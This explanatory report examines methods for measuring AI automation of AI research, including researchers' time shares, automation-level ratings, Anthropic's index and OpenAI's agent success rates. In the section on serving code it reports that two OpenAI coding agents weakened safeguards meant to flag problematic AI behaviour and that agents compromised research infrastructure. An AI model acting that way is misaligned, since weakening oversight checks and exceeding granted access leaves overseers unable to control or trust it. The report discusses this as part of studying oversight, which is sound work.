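Some of these mistakes matter a great deal when someone uses the time shares to estimate the effects of automation. If a researcher's diary records three hours a day for running experiments, and an agent learns to monitor them without help, the estimator will predict that she gains three hours a day. She will gain only half an hour, because she was already using the rest of that time for other things, and the experiments will take as long as before.

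Overlapping activities cause a different problem. If respondents can count the same hour as both coding and debugging, the shares can add up to more than 100%. If they have to choose one, two people with identical weeks may choose differently. Agents make the choice harder. Suppose a researcher spends an hour supervising four agents, of which two are writing code, one is fixing a bug and one is watching a training run. The survey could count this as half an hour of coding and a quarter of an hour each of debugging and monitoring, or as an hour of supervision. Counting it as supervision would show a larger fall in her coding time, even though she did the same work.

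Averages can also hide differences between roles. If one person on a team of ten does nothing but look after training runs and the other nine never touch them, the team spends an average of 10% of its time on this work. An agent that took it over completely would free that person for the whole week and save the other nine no time. The team would speed up only if that person could usefully do something else. Owen's participants may have differed in a similar way, since running experiments was a serious burden for some and barely worth mentioning for others.

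How researchers spend their time also depends on the phase of the project. A researcher may mostly read in the first weeks, then mostly write code, then mostly analyse results and explain them to colleagues. A survey of a single week covers only one phase for each person. These differences should roughly average out across hundreds of people on unrelated projects, but not if much of the company is in the same phase, for instance in the last weeks before it releases a model.

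People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. The tools have improved greatly since. In a 2026 follow-up, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up, but could not measure by how much, because some developers would not take part if they might have to work without AI and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

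Misjudging how much time AI saves can also distort time shares, because an estimator may need that figure to work out how researchers spent their time before AI. Suppose a researcher now codes for four hours a week and believes AI makes her five times as fast. By her estimate, the same coding would have taken twenty hours without AI. If AI only makes her twice as fast, it would have taken eight. Even if she reports the four hours accurately, the estimate of her earlier coding time is two and a half times the true figure.

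Even an accurate answer about time can differ from an answer about value. Someone might use AI to build a set of interactive charts in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. If she would never have made them without AI, she hasn't saved two days. OpenAI asked 101 people about value for its November report. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff, in a hypothetical trade, to have the most advanced agents for three months. This suggests that they find the agents very useful, but it doesn't show which activities now take less time.

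### Tracking time over the years

A single survey would soon be out of date. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that AI companies regularly track how researchers divide their time, as one of several measures of automation and its effects.

They think the data would help show how much of the work AI has taken over and whether people still oversee it. AI that handles routine coding could leave researchers more time to check experiments and look for errors. But a company could also use that time to make its models more capable, which might increase the need for checking. Records of how researchers spend their time would help outsiders see which is happening, provided that checking AI's work has its own category.

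Chan and colleagues consider researchers' time allocation one of the more feasible measures of oversight to start with. As a measure of the extent of automation, they think it would take somewhat more effort to collect than the number of researchers or a record of how a company uses its compute. They suggest that third parties, such as nonprofit research organisations, build the time-tracking software, which would help make figures comparable across companies because each would otherwise have to invent its own categories.

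Chan and colleagues also warn that no single measurement tracks automation perfectly. If a team's coding hours fall by half, agents may have taken over the coding, or the team may have moved to a project that needs less of it. Records of whether people or agents wrote the code would help distinguish the two. Publishing some of the data could reveal commercial secrets or intrude on individuals' privacy, so Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some measurements only with auditors or selected government officials.

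Some estimates already rely on figures like these. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's index, which measures how much AI R&D its models lead, weights tasks by human working time. Any error in those times would affect the index even if every rating of the AI's work were correct.

The table lists the evidence on each activity's share of researchers' time. Except where noted, it comes from Owen's eight participants and describes work before agents were widely used.

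| Activity | What is known about the time it takes | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems and planning | Quick compared with engineering, though six participants stressed its importance | Fairly firm as a ranking; no percentage, and it overlaps with reading and design |
| Coding and implementing experiments | Time-consuming for all eight; estimates of what an agent could save ranged from hours or days per project to 60% of one person's time | Firm that it took a lot of time in 2024; weak as a percentage |
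| Debugging | Time-consuming for all eight; about 70% of one person's coding time | Weak as a percentage: one person, using a broad definition |
| Creating and selecting data | Takes significant effort, according to one participant | Weak |
| Running and monitoring experiments | A heavy burden for some people with large runs; barely mentioned by those with small ones | Fairly firm that it depends on the role; no percentages |
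| Analysing results | A normal part of the work, but Owen's main findings do not include how long it takes | Hours unknown |
| Reading | Seven participants mentioned it, typically early in a project | Firm that it takes time; hours unknown |
| Communication | Six participants discussed it, mostly as informal talk within a project | Firm that it takes time; hours unknown |
| Checking AI's work | Could take a growing share as agents do more, as Chan and colleagues suggest | A plausible expectation; hours unknown |

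## Rating how far each activity is automated

After listing the activities and roughly estimating the hours each one takes, an estimator judges how much of the work AI does. Three organisations tried this in different ways in 2026. Epoch AI's writers rated the tasks on their list themselves. Anthropic had Claude produce the ratings from the company's records. OpenAI sorted what its agents had written by the kind of work it was for, without rating anything.

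### A scale from 0 to 5

Denain, Kwon and Ho rated each task by how much they think current AI automates it. The table paraphrases the scale they published with Epoch AI. The examples are invented, and all concern one task from the mathematics project, which is to build an evaluation for a kind of mathematics that existing tests don't cover.

| Level | What it means | Building the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
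| 0: Not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes the problems and the marking program herself |
| 1: Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, but the work goes on as before | She asks a chatbot which mathematics tests already exist |
| 2: Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | An AI tool drafts pieces of the marking program, and she reads every line |
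| 3: Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | An agent writes the problems, then the marking program; she decides what counts as a correct answer and makes the two fit |
| 4: Leads | AI does most of the task from a broad request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for a test of multi-step algebra, looks over a sample of the problems, asks for harder ones and accepts the result |
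| 5: Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Agents notice the gap in the existing tests, build a new one and start using it |

The lower levels of the scale are defined mostly by how much AI helps, and levels 3 and up by who directs the work. AI that works more autonomously often helps more, but not always. An agent might complete a task from a broad request, which is level 4, but save no time because checking the result takes as long as doing the work by hand. A level 2 assistant might halve the time by helping with only the slowest step.

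The scale also combines what AI can do with what people let it do. If an agent could start large training runs well but the company doesn't allow it to, a rater who looks at how the work gets done will give that task a low level, while a rater who looks at ability will give it a high one.

Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings "quite subjective" and suggest that internal benchmarks could improve them. These would be easier to build for some tasks than others. To test how well an agent catches problems in a training run, a company could give it the logs from a hundred old runs, some of which failed, and count how many failures it spots. Research judgement is harder to test, so ratings of it depend most on opinion. When deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, for example, a company knows how the recipes it scaled up in the past turned out, but not how the ones it rejected would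 have done.

Expert rating is still the method that needs the fewest resources, and it can cover work that leaves no records. But Denain, Kwon and Ho don't work at the companies whose research they rated, and ratings go out of date quickly. They published theirs in June and expect to have to revise them as AI improves. Anthropic's figures suggest that even a few months can make a large difference.

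### Anthropic's index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which uses levels much like Epoch AI's. The procedure has five steps:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes, with broad kinds of work dividing into narrower ones. The narrowest level has 378 nodes, and the other 164 are the groups above them.
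3. Claude investigated how people and AI do the work in each.
4. A separate Claude rated the level of automation.
5. Anthropic weighted the ratings by human working time and added up the share of work at each level.

The 378 narrow activities are about six times as many as Epoch AI's tasks, and each contains about forty of the original 15,000 on average. Because they come from records rather than brainstorming, they can include work nobody would have thought to list, such as new chores that agents have created. But records capture some activities better than others. Fixing a bug produces code and messages, while an hour spent wondering whether a project is worth continuing may leave no record.

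In August, Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic (level 4), up from under 1% in February. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) reports that AI had at least a level 3 role in more than 90% of the work, and that none of it was at level 5. At least 64% must therefore have been at level 3, where an agent does large pieces of a task while a person directs it closely.

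The index describes how Anthropic divides and supervises its work, which, as EconoTimes points out, is different from how good AI is at research. Its article responded to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's claim that someone at Anthropic had given him a nine-month timeline for AI to beat human researchers at AI research. The index can't confirm or refute such a forecast. An activity may be at level 3 because Claude needs close direction or because the company wants a person to make the decisions. Claude may also lead work that a good researcher would do better, if Claude's version is good enough and much cheaper.

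### Which hours the weights count

"Human working time" could mean the hours people now spend on an activity or the hours it would take them without AI, and the difference is large. The first reading is plainer, and a company can at least observe those hours.

Suppose that AI-led activities take a fifth of the human time they would take without AI, and that all other activities take two thirds. If the 26% is a share of current hours, then 26 of every 100 hours people work now go to AI-led activities. Without AI, those activities would take 130 hours and the rest would take 111, so Claude would be leading 54% of the work, measured by the hours people would need without AI. If the 26% is instead a share of the hours people would need without AI, then 26 of every 100 of those hours shrink to about 5 and the other 74 to about 49, so AI-led activities take up only about 10% of people's current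 time.

Weighting by current hours can also understate automation as it advances. When an agent takes over an activity, people spend less time on it, so it counts for less in the index. The company could automate a large part of its work while the AI-led share barely rose. Level 5 activities would almost disappear from the index, because by definition they take little or no human time. However, the weighting doesn't seem to explain the absence of level 5 in August, since EconoTimes reports that Anthropic found no tasks at that level.

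Weighting by unaided hours avoids this problem, but somebody has to estimate how long people would have needed for work they didn't do. Anthropic did this in a study of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations by having Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI, and how long it took with AI. Weights made this way would be an AI model's judgement. They could also exaggerate the work AI does, because people now give agents jobs they would never have considered worth doing by hand.

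Anyone using the index to calculate a speedup therefore has to decide first whether it is based on current hours or unaided hours. The 26% is a share of what is left after AI has already saved people time if the hours are current, but a share of the original work if they are unaided, which the simplest version of the calculation requires.

### Claude as a judge of its own work

Anthropic uses its own models to produce the ratings and, EconoTimes reports, considers the index to be at an early stage. One Claude investigates and another gives the rating, which should make mistakes easier to trace because someone can compare the findings with the rating. Splitting the work does less to prevent mistakes, because the two may share blind spots and the rater can't consider anything the investigator missed. Some of the evidence may also come from Claude, since agents write many of the notes and summaries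 of their own work.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic would prefer a high or low figure. A high figure would support the case for slowing AI development that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same month, partly on the grounds that AI has begun to build the next generation of AI. It would also make Claude look capable. A low figure would make it easier to argue that the company is far from the thresholds in its safety framework.

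Even a small bias in Claude's ratings could substantially change the estimate that 26% of Anthropic's work is AI-led. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on how closely a person directs the work, which is hard to judge from records. If 90% of the work is at level 3 or 4, and Claude wrongly rates a tenth of the level 3 work as level 4, the true AI-led share would be 19%. If it instead wrongly rates a tenth of the level 4 work as level 3, the true share would be 29%. The first error changes the estimate more because there is more level 3 work to misjudge.

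Comparing Claude's ratings with people's would help to detect such a bias, but some agreement would occur by chance. Two raters who assigned levels at random, each putting 65% of tasks at level 3, 26% at level 4 and 9% lower, would agree on about half the tasks. If Claude and a human rater with the same proportions agreed on 75% of tasks, that would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.5. The direction of the disagreements would also matter, since they would partly cancel out if they went both ways but not if Claude kept choosing the higher level.

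Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. A researcher may remember a clever correction she made and forget the hours the agent worked without her, or she may underestimate how much guidance she gave. It would be better for both the people who did the work and outsiders to rate the same random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

Park (2026), in the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, says outside verification of the index would require a common method and a check on the rating model by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic held a workshop with outside experts to look for weaknesses in its proposed measurements. It also plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company to monitor measurements like this one, and says it will give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Until companies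 share a method, differences between their figures may only reflect where each company drew the line between levels 3 and 4.

### Sorting agents' output by activity

Agents log their work, so a company can also sort those logs by activity. Denain, Kwon and Ho suggested classifying AI companies' internal logs into uses such as writing code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next. OpenAI did something similar within three months. It sorted its coding agents' tokens into Epoch AI's categories and found that the agents' work had spread beyond code to technical help and monitoring, but hardly to high-level planning.

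This method doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI "collaborates" or "leads", and a company can repeat it every month. It is good at showing when people start giving agents a new kind of work. For instance, the growth in monitoring suggests that OpenAI's researchers began to trust agents with runs in progress, or at least to try them on such runs.

Growth in a single category is harder to interpret because agents were doing more of everything. Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. A category could grow severalfold over that period and still become a smaller share of agents' work.

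The totals may also not reflect a typical researcher's use. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, but one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A breakdown by tokens therefore gives heavy users far more weight. If the heaviest users mostly write code or leave agents monitoring large runs, those activities will dominate the breakdown even if most of their colleagues use agents for other things.

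The amount of output also doesn't show how much time agents save. An agent that writes 5,000 lines of code may save a researcher a week, or no time if she throws the code away. The Claude agent that found the faulty debugging flag at Anthropic saved days of work, but the useful part of its output was the name of one setting. An agent that fails and tries again produces more tokens than one that succeeds immediately, so a better model could produce fewer tokens. An agent that watches a run all night can fill a log with reports that nothing is wrong and save the researcher no time, because she would have been asleep anyway.

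Time saved is the time a person would have needed without AI minus the time she spent with it. Token counts don't measure either. The pair of estimates in Anthropic's study of customer conversations comes closer. A company could apply the same method to its research logs and report hours saved in each category, but a model would produce the estimates, which carries risks.

Companies can at least test whether they have sorted the logs correctly. In a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read the transcript of each session and assign it to one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic then compared these labels with data the software had recorded automatically, including whether the session added or deleted lines of code. The data showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code.

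That check is useful, but it works best for coding, because no automatic record can confirm that a session was about planning. The figure also doesn't show how many sessions changed code but were given a different label.

The measured share of planning depends on whether a company counts sessions or tokens. Planning or exploring made up 14% of Claude Code sessions, whereas high-level planning made up a minimal share of tokens at OpenAI. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies cover different people and "exploring" is much broader than setting research priorities. But even for the same people, planning would make up a larger share of sessions than of tokens, since a short conversation about what to do next counts as one session, just as hours of coding can.

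### Treating levels as quantities

The numbers on the automation scale rank the levels but don't measure how far apart they are. Moving an activity from level 1 to level 2 may save a few minutes a day, while moving it from level 4 to level 5 may free a person completely.

Average ratings are misleading because two teams with the same average can save different amounts of human time, and the ratings alone don't show which saved more. Suppose one team's activities are all at level 3, while another team has half its work at level 1, where AI changes little, and half at level 5, where AI does all of it. Both average 3. The second team still works about half its original hours. If level 3 cuts human time by a third, the first team works two thirds of its original hours and has saved less than the second. If level 3 cuts human time by two thirds, the first team works one third of its original hours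 and has saved more.

Anthropic avoids averaging by reporting the share of work at level 4. But a share above a cut-off can jump when the work has changed only a little. Perhaps in February agents could do many activities nearly unaided but needed slightly too many corrections to count as leading them. A modest gain in reliability could then have moved a lot of work to level 4 at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% shows that something changed quickly at Anthropic, but Claude was not necessarily doing 26 times as much.

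The same problem affects forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) By Todd's extrapolation, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and near full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

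The projected date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the share at level 4 was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 100% in early 2028. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve forecasters often use for the spread of a technology, passes 90% around the start of February 2027. Two data points are not enough to tell which is right. Both projections also assume that the remaining activities are no harder to automate than the curve implies, but those still at level 3 may be there because they need the most judgement. Even 100% at level 4 would not be full automation, because people would still supervise all of the work.

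### The human time in AI-led work

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) sensibly puts "leads" in quotation marks, because by definition a person still supervises AI-led work, corrects its course and approves the result. Suppose a task would take a researcher ten hours by hand. With an agent, she might spend half an hour explaining the task, half an hour answering questions and an hour checking the work, for an activity speedup of five. If checking takes four hours, the speedup is only two, but the task is at level 4 in both cases.

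Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. People therefore have to spend a great deal of time checking the output or leave some of it unread.

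Many of Anthropic's employees monitor chains of agents and build tools that show what the agents are doing. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". One such tool may serve dozens of activities, so the time spent building it doesn't clearly belong to any one of them. An estimate that counts only the supervision within each task will leave out this work and overstate the speedup.

The gains may still be real. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. But these employees may have worked just as many hours, spending less of that time doing tasks and more of it directing agents.

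In OpenAI's records from six months of 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon spent rethinking the approach. A rater might reasonably put a task with the first kind of intervention at level 4 and a task with the second at level 3.

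## Coding, debugging and running experiments

An automation rating gives a rough idea of who directs the work, but it doesn't measure how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI has estimated these success rates from its own records. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) takes these figures from the company's November report, along with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

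Agents are about three times as likely to complete one of these two engineering activities as the other, so an estimate that uses a single success rate for all engineering will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

### How OpenAI estimates success

In the method OpenAI described in September, an AI agent reviews the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents, estimates how long each would have taken a person, and judges whether the coding agent succeeded. OpenAI dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its graph of success rates omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November figures, so they aren't a direct continuation of the September ones.

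Dropping the uncertain cases makes the published rate too high if agents do worse at tasks with unclear outcomes. A bug fix that passes its tests has a clear outcome, but a rewritten data-cleaning program may not, because nobody knows whether it removed the right documents.

The classifier can also misjudge how long a task would take a person. If it tends to overestimate, some one-hour tasks end up in the two-to-four-hour band and raise that band's success rate. Epoch AI ran into a related problem when it used AI models to estimate the human effort behind 7,524 proposed code changes. Three models from different companies each estimated the hours from a description of the change and a sample of the code, and Epoch AI took the median. But the models were given only one change at a time, so their estimates couldn't account for code that came from somewhere else or had already counted towards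 another change. Epoch AI removed six changes for this reason. Taking the median reduces the effect of one bad estimate but doesn't correct a mistake that all three models make.

Counting only the tasks that agents complete without anyone stepping in is a strict standard, and it clearly leaves out many tasks on which an agent was useful. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so the overall success rate was more than twice the unaided rate. If that were still true in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that more than 70% of these tasks eventually succeeded. The true figure may well be lower, because agents probably needed less help by then.

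### Research code

Before agents, a researcher testing an idea had to read the existing code, find what to change, make the changes and get the program to run. Now she can describe the experiment and leave the rest to an agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 13 times as much for the median employee in a legal role.

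The success rates for two-to-eight-hour tasks are probably the best guide to how often agents succeed at research code, since code makes up so much of what researchers delegate. How much time delegating saves depends on how much time a failed attempt wastes. For example, a researcher might have a task that would take six hours by hand, and need an hour to explain it to an agent and check the result, whether or not the agent succeeds. If it fails, she does the whole task herself. At March's success rate of 13%, she would spend an average of 6.2 hours per task, slightly more than without the agent. At October's 35%, she would spend 4.9 hours, an activity speedup of about 1.2. She breaks even at a success rate of 17%.

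This calculation is pessimistic, because she can often rescue a failing attempt with a correction or reuse part of the code. But it shows how a rise in the success rate from 13% to 35% can turn delegation from a waste of time into something she does routinely, even though the agent still fails most of the time.

The researcher still has to say exactly what she wants and make sure the code tests it. In the mathematics project, she wanted to replace 5% of the web text with worked solutions. An agent might add the solutions without removing anything, so that the second model trains on more data than the first. The program would run without errors and the scores might go up, but she couldn't tell whether the solutions or the extra data had caused the improvement. A classifier that only checked whether the experiment ran would count this as a success. Some researchers OpenAI interviewed for its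 November report complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

### Infrastructure and serving code

Infrastructure code is the shared software that loads data for many experiments, spreads training over thousands of chips, saves copies of the model and schedules jobs. Specialised teams used to write nearly all of it, but agents have made it easier for other people to contribute. In July 2026 the technology publication Every described product managers, data scientists and researchers at OpenAI using Codex, the company's coding agent, to write and submit code for its internal systems. People can now fix a tool that annoys them instead of waiting for the team that owns it. However, the engineers who maintain those systems then have more code to look after, much of it from people who don't know the systems well.

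Serving code runs a finished model and returns its answers. Besides serving customers, it lets researchers run evaluations and, in some kinds of training, generate the answers that a model learns from. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents completed 25% of tasks involving serving code unaided. The other 75% includes any task that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, goes too far in calling it a failure rate.

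People also have to decide what agents may change. In an October incident report, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reports. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that runs isolated environments for training. It restored the service with significant new restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, fell sharply while teams adapted. An estimate based on success rates alone would leave out this kind of disruption.

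### Debugging

Debugging by hand means reading the error message, guessing at a cause, changing something and running the program again, often many times. An agent can go through the same cycle quickly, and tedium doesn't slow it down. Claude found the faulty debugging flag at Anthropic this way. In another Anthropic example, Claude diagnoses a broken pipeline (a chain of programs that feed each other), repairs it and tests the repair, then asks an engineer whether to deploy it.

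In that case, the engineer only has to make a decision, but that may take time. If the pipeline supplies data to fifty experiments, she needs to know whether the repair will change their results halfway through.

The evidence on debugging consists mostly of cases like these, which companies chose to publish because they went well. The cases also involve programs that visibly stopped working, so the agent could see that something was wrong and, once the crash disappeared, had reason to think the fix had worked. Many serious bugs in research cause no crash. If a mistake in the marking program lowers a model's score by two points, an agent has nothing to investigate until somebody finds the score suspicious. Noticing such bugs still depends largely on a researcher who knows roughly what the result should look like.

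### Launching and monitoring runs

Launching an experiment used to involve a lot of clerical work, such as tracking training jobs in a spreadsheet, as one of Owen's interviewees did in 2024. An agent can fill in the settings, submit the jobs, resubmit any that crash and keep the records. The researcher decides which runs are worth the computing time.

Experiments have become easier to launch, but this hasn't led to a dramatic increase in how many are run. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) interprets the charts in the November report as showing that the number then almost levelled off. Use of coding agents and lines of code per contributor both rose steeply over the same period. Growth in experiments may have slowed because researchers were waiting for compute rather than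 code. They may also have been running larger or better-chosen experiments, which a simple count wouldn't show.

Once a run has started, somebody has to watch it, mainly by tracking the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. The loss should fall fairly smoothly, so a sudden jump means trouble. Researchers used to check the charts during the day and, for important runs, take turns being on call at night. An agent can check every few minutes, compare the loss with that of earlier runs, search the logs for failing machines and restart the run from the last saved copy of the model.

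Agents succeeded at monitoring without help 79% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the runs had problems. If 80 out of 100 runs go smoothly, an agent that always reports that everything is fine will be right 80 times and catch no faults. A company deciding whether to rely on agents for overnight monitoring would want to know what fraction of real faults they catch and how often they raise false alarms.

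People still handle the unusual cases. If the training loss rises slowly for two days, for example, someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier checkpoint or abandon the run. A wrong decision on a large run can waste far more than the engineer's salary.

### Technical support

OpenAI's staff say that agents excel at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Researchers whose experiments wouldn't run used to post a question in an internal channel or go to another team's office hours, but now they can ask an agent that has access to the code and logs. Posts asking for help and office-hours attendance at OpenAI have fallen, which supports the staff's claim. One team has stopped holding office hours and now spends the time improving its systems.

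The decline is good evidence because it measures what researchers did rather than what they thought of the tools. It also reflects time saved by the people who used to answer the questions, which wouldn't appear on the researchers' own timesheets. But fewer questions don't prove that the agents' answers are right. Researchers may accept a workaround that an expert would have advised against, and the team that owns a system may never learn that it keeps confusing people. The questions that still reach human experts are probably harder than before, so the experts' workload may have fallen by less than the number of posts.

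### Why monitoring is easier than serving code

Part of the gap between 79% and 25% probably comes from how quickly an agent can check its work. A training run continuously produces metrics, and their expected range is roughly known. If the agent restarts a crashed run, it can check within minutes whether the loss is falling again. Most mistakes also do limited damage, because a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of someone's time and a saved copy of the model limits what a bad restart can destroy.

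Code that serves models to users gives slower and less reliable feedback. An agent might change how the system stores its intermediate calculations so that each chip can handle more requests. The new code could pass every test, but a week later, under heavy traffic, two long requests overwrite each other's memory and a few users get nonsense. To avoid this, the agent would have had to understand how the memory, scheduler and traffic interact, including details that engineers may never have written down.

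Small chances of error also compound in a large system. If a change requires ten connected edits and an agent has an 87% chance of getting each one right, it will get all ten right only about 25% of the time. Agents can do better by testing their work and fixing mistakes, but only if the tests reveal them.

More broadly, agents can be expected to do well where success is easy to check, because developers can train models on such tasks using reinforcement learning, with a computer marking the answers automatically. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on several measures since the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. Serving code is only partly easy to check. A computer can easily measure how fast a server responds, but it is much harder to check that the server will behave correctly in every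 situation.

Some of the gap may be unrelated to these differences. Monitoring tasks might be shorter, and the count may include many uneventful runs. Researchers may also give agents only routine monitoring but ask them to attempt serious changes to the serving code.

### Researchers choose what to delegate

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that researchers gave to agents. People who use agents every day learn what agents do well and tend not to give them tasks they expect to go badly, so the success rate across all research tasks is probably lower.

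Suppose a team has a hundred tasks of two to four hours and gives agents the fifty that look most suitable. At a success rate of 46%, agents complete 23 of them. If they could complete only ten of the other fifty, their success rate on all hundred would be 33%. Applying the 46% rate to the whole workload would overestimate the number of tasks agents could complete by 13, or about 40%.

The bias could occasionally run the other way. Starting an agent takes very little effort, so a researcher may give it a task she expects it to fail. If researchers did this often, agents' success rate on delegated tasks could be lower than it would be on the rest of the researchers' work.

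The trend is also hard to interpret because the tasks people delegate change over time, as OpenAI cautions. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If 26% of delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If 72% are routine, it is 46%. The whole rise between March and October could therefore have happened without any improvement in the agents, if researchers had learned to delegate mostly routine tasks.

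Such a large shift is unlikely, and the models certainly improved in those months. People also seem to have begun asking for more ambitious work, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Sorting tasks by length corrects for some of this, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March. The agents could have improved by more or less than the doubled success rate suggests.

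### Google DeepMind's fixed test

A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, because every model attempts the same ones. Gemini 4 Argon completed about half of its runs on Google DeepMind's internal test of 74 machine-learning engineering tasks. This is close to OpenAI's 46%, but the two figures measure different things, because OpenAI's depends on what its researchers delegated that month and Google's depends on which tasks the test's designers chose.

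A model that completes half of the runs could always succeed at half of the tasks and never at the others, or it could succeed at every task half the time. In the first case, engineers could hand over 37 kinds of task completely. In the second, they couldn't fully rely on the model for any task, but they could run it several times and keep the best result, provided they could recognise it. The second model would therefore be much more useful for tasks with a clear test of success than for those where checking takes as long as doing the work.

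Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI R&D are becoming automated but that humans remain involved.

A fixed test also becomes less informative as models improve, since it can't distinguish between models that solve nearly everything in it. Replacing it requires harder tasks, which someone has to work through by hand to find out how long they take. METR has the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

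### The 2024 prediction

In 2024, all eight of Owen's interviewees expected automation to centre on engineering, and at OpenAI it has. Their prediction gave less guidance on which kinds of engineering would be automated first. Owen's debugging example, an error in the timing of operations on a chip, is more like work on serving code than like watching a loss curve. An agent might fix the error quickly if it appeared on every run, but could struggle if it appeared once a week under heavy load. Some engineering of this kind could remain difficult for agents even after they become good at research tasks usually considered more intellectual, such as summarising papers or proposing simple experiments.

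## Choosing ideas, interpreting results, reading and coordinating

OpenAI can estimate how often agents succeed at engineering because people can usually tell whether a program works. It is much harder to tell whether an agent chose a good research question or drew the right conclusion from a strange result. Toner and colleagues call tasks like these "messy", meaning that the instructions are vague, the work depends on a lot of background knowledge or on other people, or success is hard to measure. Most tests of AI leave out messy tasks because clean ones are easier to write and mark.

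Toner and colleagues rank the abilities that AI research requires, from engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and ideation, to strategy and leadership at the top. Ideation includes proposing experiments and interpreting their results. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for ideation or for strategy and leadership. Later that year, two groups tested whether agents could carry out a whole project, including coming up with the ideas.

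### Testing agents on whole projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one people recently invented. (Owen also carried out the 2024 interviews.) The agents had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method the models had never seen.

A language model learning to program by trial and error usually gets a single number for each attempt, such as 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails. The number doesn't show which line was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the computer often returns something more useful, such as an error message, and presents a method called SDPO that uses it without needing a stronger model as teacher. The model rereads its attempt alongside the message, which changes what it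 would have written at each point. Training then moves the model towards those choices, so that it learns to make them without the message.

Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The agents had no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, implement it, analyse the results and keep trying until they succeeded or gave up. They were scored on their improvement as a percentage of the improvement from SDPO, a human-designed method, so matching SDPO would score 100%.

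In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of AI use, separate credits for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

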